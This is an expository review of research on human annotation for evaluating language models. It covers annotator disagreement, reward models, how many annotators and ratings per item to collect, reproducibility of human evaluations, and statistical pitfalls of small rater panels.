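In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset with three to five ratings per comparison. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted their causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per comparison.

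Length was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref, playing a part in 38% of cases. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53. Layout, ambiguous requests, and differences in how both chatbots declined a request each played a part in 20%. Factual errors and other faults played a part in only 14%.

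Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. If an annotator had skimmed both answers about necklaces and chosen one almost at random, the result would also look like a disagreement about length.

People can be quite inconsistent with themselves when choosing between chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The experiment was small and concerned how chatbots use their memory of a user, but it suggests that slips may also explain much of the disagreement in MultiPref.

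### Reward models and split votes

Developers also use preferences to train chatbots. They first train a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to score answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They usually train the reward model only on majority labels.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when people were divided as when they agreed. They tested whether small differences in score could identify the comparisons on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.46, and one trained on every individual label scored 0.44. Collecting several labels therefore did not help when a single score for each answer had to represent both quality and disagreement.

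A model judge similarly named a winner about as often when people were divided (73.8% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A chatbot that follows a cautious policy would lose many of these comparisons, even though some annotators preferred the refusal.

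As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict each answer's average score and how widely people's scores vary around it. On MultiPref, the best of these models raised the measure from 0.46 to 0.62 and predicted people's preferences as accurately as before. A score of 0.62 is better than guessing, but the model would still misclassify many comparisons.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise votes alone cannot determine both the answers' average scores and how much people's scores vary. In their model, the chance that someone prefers answer A depends on the difference between the two average scores divided by the combined spread of people's scores, so doubling every average and every spread leaves that chance unchanged. A 75% vote for A could therefore mean a small difference in average scores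 with little variation between people, or a larger difference with more variation.

Their remedy is to add two rough labels to each answer, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. This improved results on MultiPref and three other datasets. But the extra labels came from other reward models and model judges, so any bias in those could pass into the new model.

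### When one person's label matters

Relying on a single annotator is riskiest when labels are used individually. If one expert's choice becomes the gold label for a disputed answer, later averaging won't correct it. A developer who tests a model judge against such labels may give it a lower score for disagreeing with that expert, even where a second expert would have agreed with the model.

The case is less clear for training a reward model, which Jha lists among the uses at risk but did not test. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so random errors in individual labels should partly cancel, though one person's consistent preferences would not. Zhang and colleagues report that 189 people annotated MultiPref, rating an average of 225 comparisons each, so a typical annotator had little influence on the dataset.

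A win rate is most reliable when it averages over many comparisons and many people, but a small gap between two models can still depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

Those two votes were carefully chosen, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. In both, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such a result is very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, so each loss lowered the second-placed model's score more than an ordinary defeat would. The first- and second-placed models were also two versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores, and a developer could reasonably have called them tied.

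Changing the top model in MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions made it more robust. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, and the researchers found that rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart, so the experts may account for only part of the robustness.

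## What the guidelines recommend, and whether evaluations repeat

Researchers can consult published guidelines on how many annotators to recruit. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* by van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) offers a set of recommendations, which followed a survey of evaluation practices in 89 conference papers from 2018. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) conducted a similar survey of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that evaluated longer machine-written texts.

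| | Papers from 2018 | Papers from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the number of annotators | 55% | 77% |
| Median number of annotators, where given | 4 | 3 |
| Reported inter-annotator agreement | 12.5% | 46% |
| Gave any information about who the annotators were | 18% | 71% |
| Median number of texts, where given | 100 | 170 |

Reporting has improved, though perhaps by less than the table suggests, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. The number of annotators has not grown. Of the recent papers that gave a number, 32% used three annotators and 20% used two. None of them used a power analysis, which calculates how large a study must be to detect a difference of a given size. Among the papers that described their annotators, 13% used the papers' own authors, who may recognise their system's writing and want it to win.

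Researchers also use these small panels to check model judges. At one conference, the share of papers in which people and a model judge rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how such papers report their human ratings, although an error in those ratings can make a good judge look bad.

### Where the recommended numbers come from

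Van der Lee and colleagues recommend at least two annotators for qualitative analysis, such as identifying the kinds of mistakes a system makes. One person's list of problems doesn't show what another reader would have noticed. Low agreement can be useful here, since a problem that only one annotator spotted may still be real.

The guidelines repeat earlier advice to use three or more annotators for difficult coding tasks, in which annotators sort texts into categories. Two or three are enough for straightforward tasks, but the guidelines treat most evaluations of generated text as difficult. A third annotator can break a tie between two. Adding annotators improves accuracy moderately. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

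Quantitative claims about readers in general require far more people. Van der Lee and colleagues cite the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, who wrote in 2019 that most studies with fewer than 50 participants are too small and that most designs need 100 or more. Small panels often miss real differences. In the earlier worked example, people's preference for system A over system B averaged half a standard deviation above zero. With four annotators, a standard significance test would have only about an 11% chance of detecting that preference. Raising the chance to 80% would take 34 annotators, or 128 if the preference were half as strong.

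Brysbaert's numbers can be lower if each participant rates several texts, because each person's average is then steadier. But the figures of 34 and 128 already assume that everyone rates unlimited texts, so they account only for differences in taste between people. The guidelines don't settle how many ratings each text should get. Simulations such as those in Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* address that question.

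Van der Lee and colleagues prefer a large group of ordinary readers to a few experts, because experts bring their own opinions and predict readers' reactions only to a limited extent. Karpinska and colleagues gave the opposite advice after crowd workers rushed through their stories. Even an expert who reads carefully may want something different from the text than ordinary readers do, and a crowd worker who shares those readers' tastes may read too fast to form a real opinion. A study of what the public likes therefore needs many readers and some check that they are reading the text.

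An extended version of the guidelines, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), organizes the advice by study stage, from planning to release.

### Whether annotators should have to agree

Many researchers treat high agreement as proof that ratings are reliable, but scales differ on how much agreement is enough. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers on text generation from the previous decade, of which only 24 reported agreement. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62 in the five papers that used it. That is too low by Krippendorff's own scale, under which researchers should discard data below 0.67 and draw only tentative conclusions below 0.8. It barely qualifies as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, which uses that label for anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

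Amidei and colleagues object to strict thresholds of either kind. People with different education and knowledge can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful. In a pilot study, the researchers revised their instructions several times, but some disagreement always remained. Developers who insist on ratings without such variation may build systems that ignore how differently people read.

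They propose reporting correlation alongside agreement. Correlation doesn't depend on how severely each annotator scores, so it can show that a strict annotator and a lenient one rank the texts in the same order, even if they never give the same score.

Correlation is more relevant when every annotator rates every system, because differences in severity then affect all the systems alike. Van der Lee and colleagues found that 83% of the 2018 papers that gave the necessary details used this design. When a decision has a fixed cut-off, such as whether a chatbot's reply is safe enough to release, both severity and agreement matter. Correlation also accommodates less variation between annotators than the argument for it suggests. If one reader loves the first story and another loves the second, both opinions may be valid, but their ratings will have low correlation as well as low agreement.

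Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, went the other way and tried to recruit workers who would agree. They started with 200 experienced workers on Mechanical Turk and put them through two tests:

1. Each worker studied definitions of six qualities of a summary, such as coherence and faithfulness to the article, and then judged three summaries. The researchers compared the answers with their own. Workers who missed a hidden instruction or made more than one mistake were out, which left 26.
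2. The remaining workers rated 40 more summaries, about an hour's work. Twelve finished.

The researchers did not choose the twelve workers for agreeing with one another, but the eight who completed a further task had an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not taken the tests. When the researchers put untested workers into groups of five and used each group's median score, alpha rose only to 0.19. At that rate, it would take about 25 untested workers to match the consistency of one selected worker. Finding the twelve cost $514, or about $43 each.

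The selection removed careless people, since 62 of the 200 missed the hidden instruction. Another 112 followed it, but too many of their answers differed from the researchers'. Some of them had surely misunderstood the task or overlooked a repeated sentence. Others may have had a different but defensible idea of what makes a summary coherent, and the test could not distinguish between these cases.

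Agreement also did not show that the selected workers were right. On 50 random questions from the same task, the correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to tell whether the workers had good judgment or none. Selecting workers this way makes most sense for qualities that have a right answer, such as whether a summary contains a claim that the article doesn't. For likability, it would mostly select people who share the researchers' taste.

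### The case for a single expert

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products, think most small and medium-sized companies should appoint one domain expert instead of a panel. In *AI Evals*, a guide on Husain's website, they call this expert a "benevolent dictator", who can listen to colleagues' opinions but has the final say on quality. A psychologist might fill this role for a mental health chatbot, and a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents.

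They argue that relying on a single expert avoids conflicting labels and long arguments over them. If a company needs five specialists to judge one conversation, its product's scope may be too broad. Husain had given similar advice in 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised as saying that one expert is better than many because the scores stay consistent. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), another page of the guide, recommends that the expert spend half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, or 36 to 90 seconds per output.

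This is good advice for a team looking for faults to fix. If a support chatbot tells customers that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, a second opinion adds little once one person has noticed. The expert's preferences are also not a bias when the company wants its product to follow them. For example, a law firm whose senior partner must approve every letter can reasonably judge a drafting tool by whether that partner would approve its letters.

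Husain and Shankar allow for exceptions, such as a multinational company whose users come from different cultures. In that case, they recommend that several people label the same examples independently, measure their agreement, and discuss which part of the instructions caused each dispute. If rewriting the instructions doesn't settle a dispute, an expert decides and records the reason.

The advice fails when a team wants to predict what many readers will think. The trained readers whom Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited preferred human writing to a chatbot's, but general readers preferred the chatbot's. An expert from the first group could steer a storytelling app towards prose that its users like less, even as its evaluation scores improve.

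Even if the expert's standard is the right one to use, a single reading of each text may not capture it. Husain and Shankar themselves warn of "criteria drift", in which reviewers change their idea of a good answer as they see more examples. Early labels may therefore follow a different standard from later ones.

Even occasional slips by the expert can make an accurate model judge look unreliable. The guide recommends testing a model judge partly by the share of the expert's labelled failures that it catches. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs fail by the expert's settled standard, and the expert, through inattention, mislabels 10% of both the failures and the good outputs. Nine real failures and nine good outputs would then be labelled "fail". A judge that applied the expert's standard perfectly would catch only 9 of these 18, and the team might reject it. The expert could correct most of the wrong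 labels by rereading just those 18 outputs.

Husain and Shankar present their answers as opinions about what usually works, and there is little systematic evidence to compare with their experience. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* that little is known about how teams evaluate LLM systems for professional use in practice.

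### How many evaluations others could repeat

The conclusions of a published evaluation should usually hold for other annotators, and the direct way to test this is to repeat the evaluation with new ones. ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in several countries, set out to do this on a large scale.

Missing information was the first obstacle to repeating evaluations. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept 116 that reported a new human evaluation and would be practical to repeat. They excluded evaluations that would cost more than about $2,000 or that needed highly specialised annotators such as doctors. Only about 5% of the 116 papers contained enough detail to attempt a repetition. After sending up to three emails per paper, the researchers obtained the missing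 details for 20 papers, which raised the share to 17%.

Reporting was similarly incomplete in a random sample of 20 other papers. Only one provided both the texts that annotators rated and the form they filled in. The total number of annotators was clear in 14 of the 26 experiments in these papers, and the instructions were clear in three. Without the instructions, readers could not tell whether two annotators disagreed about a text or had understood the question differently.

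When the researchers did obtain full details, they sometimes found faulty scripts, reporting mistakes, or experimenters who had intervened by hand while an evaluation was running. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) explains that these problems forced the ReproHum project to rethink its whole design. The project later stopped trying to copy every detail of an original study, because a sound evaluation should produce similar results despite small differences. *HEDS 3.0* (2024) offers a partial remedy, a standard form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation.

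### How far the results moved

ReproHum measures the change in a system's score with a coefficient of variation. This is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. For two scores on a scale that starts at zero, it almost equals the difference between them as a percentage of their average. The project calls values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor.

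Belz and colleagues collected the repetitions available by 2023. The smallest change, 6, came from a simple task in which 20 people labelled the stance of each text, and the largest, 72, came from ratings of how strongly people preferred one text to another. Five repetitions compared rankings, and none of the five reproduced the original order of the systems on every criterion.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer batch of repeated evaluations. Five of the experiments show how widely the outcomes varied. Other laboratories repeated the first four once each and the fifth twice.

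| What the annotators judged | Annotators | Average coefficient of variation | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
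| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 34 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |

In total, 17 of the 29 comparisons between systems had the same result when repeated, compared with about half expected by chance. However, more than half of the comparisons come from the sentence-rewriting experiment, where several systems originally had nearly equal scores.

Scores can change a lot without affecting the conclusion. When the readability ratings were repeated, the new annotators were harsher and gave all three sources of questions 0.6 to 0.9 points less out of 5, but the order stayed the same. Harshness could not affect the summary evaluation, which gave almost identical results when repeated, because annotators picked the best and worst of four versions. Asking for comparisons does not guarantee a stable result, however. The experiment on overall quality also did so, and one of its two repetitions reversed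 the order of the systems, though only by 0.03 of a rank.

The experiment on scientific definitions is more worrying. The original pair of annotators agreed that 16% of one system's definitions contained errors, the best result of the three systems. The new pair put the figure at 57%, the worst of the three. Within each pair, the two annotators disagreed about roughly a fifth to a quarter of the definitions. Both teams would have reported similar agreement, and those figures could not have shown either team that another pair would reach a different conclusion.

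More annotators might have helped, but the table is not enough to prove it. The two experiments that kept every pair in order had five and seven annotators, and the two experiments with two annotators did worse. But the experiment on rewritten sentences had six annotators, and one system still fell from first place, with 90 points out of 100, to last place, with 46. That drop is far too large to be explained by a near tie.

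When repetitions contradict each other, Belz and colleagues (2025) now also have language models rate the texts. If the models' ratings agree strongly with the original study and one repetition, the researchers consider those results more likely to be right, but allow that the other repetition may have had unusual annotators. This check is reliable only to the extent that the models' ratings are independent of the tastes of the annotators they agree with.

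Some researchers who repeated evaluations also looked for the cause of the instability. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated an evaluation of DExperts, a method for steering what a language model writes. The researchers then asked a broader range of people, asked the same people again at another time, and tried a different definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task was probably ambiguous. Another laboratory's repetition, *ReproHum #0927-3*, produced higher scores for both DExperts and the methods it was compared with, as one would expect if the panel were more lenient.

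Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, point out that two identical experiments can give different results because of the particular annotators or texts, as well as because of bad practice. They recommend combining comparable studies in systematic reviews, which hardly exist in this field.

None of these repeat evaluations directly tests the advice to appoint a single expert. A company wants the verdict of its chosen psychologist or lawyer and can consult the same person again. But another laboratory repeating a published evaluation has to hire someone else, so a ranking based on one expert's taste could easily change.

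## Dividing a fixed budget between more texts and more annotators

An organiser who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 texts, ten for each of 100, or a hundred for each of ten. Researchers write N for the number of texts and K for the number of ratings per text, so the budget is N × K ratings. The number of annotators can vary even when N and K are fixed, since five ratings for each of 200 texts could come from the same five people or from 1,000 different ones.

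Suppose the aim is to compare the average quality of two systems, and everyone who rates a text rates both systems' versions of it. If the annotators share the work equally, the uncertainty in the result has three parts:

(standard error)² = T / (number of annotators) + V / N + E / (N × K)

T measures how much annotators differ in their preference for one system over the other, V how much the gap between the systems varies from text to text, and E the momentary error in single ratings. The budget fixes E's contribution to the overall error. With a given number of annotators, the organiser can reduce only V's contribution, by having more texts rated, so it is best to assign one annotator to each text (K = 1). Riley and colleagues found the same with real translations.

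Yet several recent simulations favour 25, 40 or even 100 ratings per item. Most of them measure how closely a system's answers match people's answers to each item, not which system writes better on average.

### Where three to five labels came from

Most projects collect three to five ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* cites *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O’Connor and colleagues, 2008) for this practice. Snow and colleagues asked whether low-paid workers on Mechanical Turk could replace experts in labelling data, including data for training software.

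One study collected ten labels per item on five tasks. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The researchers averaged the scores of one to ten workers and measured how well each average correlated with experts' scores. On average across the scales, four workers did as well as one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. The 7,000 labels for this task cost $2 in total.

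It therefore takes four untrained workers to replace one expert in labelling a headline. The experiment did not measure how many ratings are needed to compare two systems.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to recognise emotions, using the labels for those 100 headlines. On five of the seven scales, the program did better with one worker's label per headline than with one expert's. The researchers suggest that when several workers supply the single labels, their biases dilute one another, while an expert who labels everything puts the same bias into every label. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why single labels from several annotators can be good enough when labels from one annotator are not.

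Another task shows that a majority vote can catch an error that a single label misses. Workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages, and their majority vote differed from the experts' gold label only once. In that passage, the gold label classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company, which the workers had voted against nine to one.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, trace the habit of rating each summary several times to Jean Carletta's 1996 advice on building collections of labelled text. Such collections need a dependable label for every item, because other people will use the labels individually. Even for training data, Lin, Mausam and Weld argued in 2014 that it is often better to label more items once than to pay for repeated labels.

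### Simulating the choice

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the best division of a budget by simulation. The systems they simulated do not write texts. They label them, as a program that flags toxic comments does, and a good system gives the answers that people would give. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the answers in a real dataset, so that the simulated items divide people about as much as the real ones do.
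2. Choose N and K, create N items, and draw K human answers for each. These answers are the reference.
3. Draw K answers per item for system A from the same spread of opinion as the human answers. No system could match people better than this.
4. Draw answers for system B in the same way, but distort the spread slightly.
5. Score both systems against the reference and record the difference.
6. Repeat this many times, then do it again with the answers of A and B shuffled together, so that neither is better. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs with a difference at least as large as the one between the real A and B.

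Since A is better by construction, a good design should give a p-value close to zero. The researchers tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings to find the smallest that brought it down to 0.05. The table shows the results for two ways of scoring the systems. Accuracy is how often the system's most common answer to an item matches the people's most common answer. Total variation compares the system's whole distribution of answers to each item with the people's.

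| Dataset | Ratings needed for accuracy | Best K | Ratings needed for total variation | Best K | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| D3, offensive comments | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | about 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | about 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

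On every dataset, at least one scoring method needed 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten per item. The exception was the first question about jobs, where three of the four methods tested needed only 250 ratings, with one per item.

### Majority labels and whole distributions

A hypothetical comment shows why the two methods favour opposite designs. Suppose 80% of people would call it harmless and 20% toxic. System A answers "harmless" 80% of the time and system B 70% of the time. With a hundred answers each from people, system A and system B, the majority answer is "harmless" for all three, so both systems get full marks for accuracy. With one answer from each, A agrees with a randomly chosen person 68% of the time and B 62% of the time, and the difference becomes visible over a few thousand comments.

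Total variation can detect the gap between 80% and 70% directly, but only if each item has enough ratings. A share estimated from five ratings has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, too large to reliably detect a 10-point gap. With a hundred ratings, the standard error is 4 points.

Pandita and colleagues illustrate this with simulated toxicity ratings. They held the budget at 2,500 and counted how often the better system came out ahead.

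| K | N | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The low accuracy figures at the bottom probably reflect ties, since with ten items both systems can easily match every majority label. For total variation, the two extremes did best, ahead of the usual five ratings. Google Research, where two of the researchers work, similarly concludes that three to five ratings give neither a broad view of the items nor a detailed view of opinion on each.

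But in this example, 250 ratings per item beat one rating per item by only one percentage point. The case for very large K is also weaker than the first table suggests, because the winning designs use so few items. One of them has 240 people judging a single tweet. That can work in a simulation that distorts B's answers at random, regardless of subject. But a real system might fail only on sarcasm or medical questions, and a sample of seven comments could easily contain neither.

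In the same simulations, the best way to split the budget was different when judged by confidence intervals instead of p-values. For total variation, the intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item on all five datasets. A design that is good at detecting a difference between two systems can therefore be poor at estimating its size.

Pandita and colleagues could not check their recommendations against new human ratings, because that would have meant collecting several datasets larger than anyone needs. They also tried only one way of making system B worse.

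### Smaller differences need far more ratings

The figure of 1,000 ratings comes from runs in which system B was fairly easy to tell from A. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly the number of ratings needed rises when the systems are closer. Homan and colleagues ran a similar simulation with numerical ratings from seven datasets, shifting system B's average rating for each item by a random amount up to a set limit. They scored each system by mean absolute error, the average distance across items between the system's mean rating and the human annotators' mean rating.

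For toxic comments, the budget needed was 500 ratings at a limit of 0.2, 2,000 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.05. Halving the limit multiplied the ratings needed by four or five, roughly in line with the usual square-root rule. For tweets about Brexit, the budget rose from 10,000 to 100,000 ratings, and no tested design was enough at the smallest limit. The real Brexit dataset has 1,120 tweets with six labels each, or 6,720 labels in total.

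Homan and colleagues conclude that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many purposes, and that a test set of 1,000 items needs at least 25 ratings per item if the measure is mean absolute error. This is because, as with total variation, even a perfect system will appear to miss people's average rating of an item if that average comes from only a few answers.

They also tried a method that counts only the items on which A comes closer than B. They argue that this method benefits more from extra items, because a small change in an item's score seldom changes the winner. Their detailed results support this only in part. When the two systems were far apart, counting wins usually needed fewer ratings per item than mean absolute error did. But with a limit of 0.1, the best K was 100 for both methods on six of the seven datasets.

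These experiments, like those of Pandita and colleagues, concern systems that output the kind of ratings people give. Homan and colleagues say that their approach can be adapted to systems that write texts, by simulating the ratings each system's texts receive and dropping the human reference. If an organiser then compares two average ratings, the formula at the start of this section applies again, and it favours more texts.

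### Following each annotator across items

Both simulations treat every rating as independent, as if each person rated only one item. In practice, most people rate many items, and a strict person is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, which shares its four authors with the two earlier papers, drops this assumption and draws ratings from real datasets that record who gave each one.

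The researchers used three ways of drawing a simulated study from the data. The simplest picks new annotators separately for every item, which ignores each annotator's rating habits. The second, used for DICES-350, where everyone rated every conversation, picks one group of annotators and uses their ratings of all the chosen conversations. The third, used for the toxicity data, where the same few people rated all 20 comments in a batch, picks whole batches and then annotators within each batch.

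Keeping track of the annotators made differences harder to detect. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For mean absolute error, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100, although 1,000 ratings in total were still enough. In these runs, the researchers scrambled 30% of system B's answers. When they scrambled only 20%, they could not reliably distinguish the systems by accuracy at any budget up to 50,000 ratings.

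On the toxicity data, the budget needed rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. One rating per comment was still the best design for accuracy.

The simulated studies behind that last result used many annotators, so it doesn't support relying on a single one. Each batch of 20 comments had its own annotator, so 2,500 comments took 125 batches and up to 125 people. Google Research compares this kind of design to a restaurant where 1,000 people each try one meal. Using a single annotator would be like having one person try all 1,000 meals.

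DICES gives a fairer test of the single-annotator design because the simulation used the same people for every conversation, so K = 1 meant that one person supplied the entire human reference. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* reports results for eight measures. Seven did best with 40 or 100 annotators, and precision did not reach significance at any budget.

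The toxicity result is also weakened by its dataset, which has only five real ratings per comment. A simulated study with 100 ratings per comment repeats those five, so the extra ratings add no new opinions and can hardly help. When DICES was cut to five annotators, its results began to resemble those for toxicity. Part of the difference between the datasets may therefore come from the number of annotators available rather than the task.

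### False findings from a few annotators

A small group of annotators can also make two equally good systems look different. Steen and Markert, who studied this problem in automatic summarization, surveyed 95 evaluations from papers published between 2017 and 2019 and found that only 26 fully described who had rated what. Without that description, three ratings for each of 100 summaries could have come from as few as three people or as many as 300.

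For their own data, they recruited 60 people in 20 groups of three. Each person rated the coherence of 25 summaries on a seven-point scale, for 1,500 ratings in total. Each group's summaries covered five news articles, with four summaries of each article written by software and one by a person. Agreement on individual summaries was low (alpha = 0.22), but when the researchers split the data into halves with no annotators or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96.

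They then built a statistical model of these ratings that included each annotator's harshness and liking for particular systems. They made all the systems equally good on average, so any significant difference was a false finding. Every simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary, and only the number of annotators changed. At the usual 5% threshold, a sound test should produce a false finding in about 5% of studies. Standard tests produced one in about 40% of studies when three annotators rated everything, and in about 8% when there were 60 annotators.

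The standard tests go wrong because they treat all 300 ratings as independent. If one of three annotators likes system A's style, that preference affects a hundred ratings, and the test counts it as a hundred separate signs that A is better.

Even weak preferences can cause this. Suppose they account for only 4.5% of the variation in the differences between two systems' ratings. With three annotators each rating 100 articles, the true variance of the average difference is 1 + 99 × 0.045, or about 5.5 times what the test assumes, and the rate of false findings is 40%. With 60 annotators each rating five articles, the factor is only 1.18 and the rate about 7%, close to what Steen and Markert found. The emoji study described earlier shows the same problem in real ratings.

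Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. One is to analyse the ratings with a multilevel model, like the ones used on DICES, that also accounts for annotators' preferences among systems. The other is to give each group of annotators its own articles and treat each group's average rating as one observation. The second method needs only a simple test, but it has to be planned in advance, and it won't work if crowd workers can rate as many texts as they like.

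Neither remedy makes three annotators enough. A correct analysis avoids most false findings by treating the evidence as weak. In the simulations, the chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply with only a few participants.

Steen and Markert recommend against collecting repeated ratings of the same summary when comparing systems. With the same number of ratings, studies that gave each annotator separate articles matched the full results at least as closely as studies in which three annotators shared articles, and usually more closely. They were also better at detecting real differences. In principle, the best design would have each annotator rate the summaries of a single article, but every new annotator has to be recruited and instructed, so a few articles each is more realistic.

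### Two ways to spend 1,000 ratings

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots writes better answers, and can pay for 1,000 ratings of the difference between them. As in the earlier worked example, A is better by 0.1 points on average, annotators' preferences vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each rating has a momentary error of 1 point. The gap between the chatbots also varies from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula then gives these chances of naming the wrong chatbot:

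| Questions (N) | Ratings per question (K) | Annotators | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 200 | 5 | 5, who each rate everything | 16% |
| 10 | 100 | 100, with 10 ratings each | 27% |
| 50 | 20 | 50, with 20 ratings each | 11% |
| 200 | 5 | 50, with 20 ratings each | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50, with 20 ratings each | 1.4% |

The developer should choose the last design. Hiring 50 people instead of five reduces the risk most, from 16% to 3.5%, and moving from five ratings per question to one reduces it further, to 1.4%. Each annotator should see both chatbots' answers to the same question. Zouhar and colleagues recommend using the same items for every system because the developer can then use a paired test, which removes the effect of differences in how hard the questions are.

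The best numbers of questions and annotators depend on how much each varies, which a pilot study can estimate. Educational testers' standard procedure for this is generalizability theory. They measure how much of the variation in scores comes from students, tasks and raters, then calculate how reliable scores would be with other combinations of tasks and raters. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, adding writing tasks made students' scores more reliable.

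Suppose a safety team wants to know how divided people are about particular replies from one chatbot. One rating per reply can't show this, because the share of people who object would always be 0% or 100%. Five ratings are not much better. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe, a panel of five still has a 16% chance of producing a majority for "unsafe". With 25 ratings, that chance falls below 2%, and the estimated share has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The team could therefore collect 25 ratings for each of 40 replies. A hundred people, drawn from all the groups whose views matter to the decision, could rate ten replies each.

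Forty replies are already a small sample of what a chatbot produces, although the simulations by Pandita and colleagues might suggest collecting even more ratings on even fewer replies. Software that predicts the missing votes could also shift the balance back towards more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested such predictions on three collections of emotion labels and found that the second additional vote on an item improved the forecast only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items gave better results than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

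The 40 replies would give a poor estimate of how often the chatbot is unsafe overall. If about a third of all ratings are "unsafe", and that share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across replies, the estimate from 40 replies has a margin of error of about 7 points. A thousand replies with one rating each would reduce the margin to about 3 points, provided enough different people rate them.

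## ChatEval: several instances of one model debate a verdict

A developer who cannot afford enough human ratings may use a model judge instead. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed that several instances of the same model discuss the text before giving a verdict, as a group of human referees might. They took the idea from research on human evaluation, citing Karpinska and colleagues for the claim that a single perspective can introduce bias and instability, and van der Lee and colleagues for the claim that best practice often has several annotators "collaborating".

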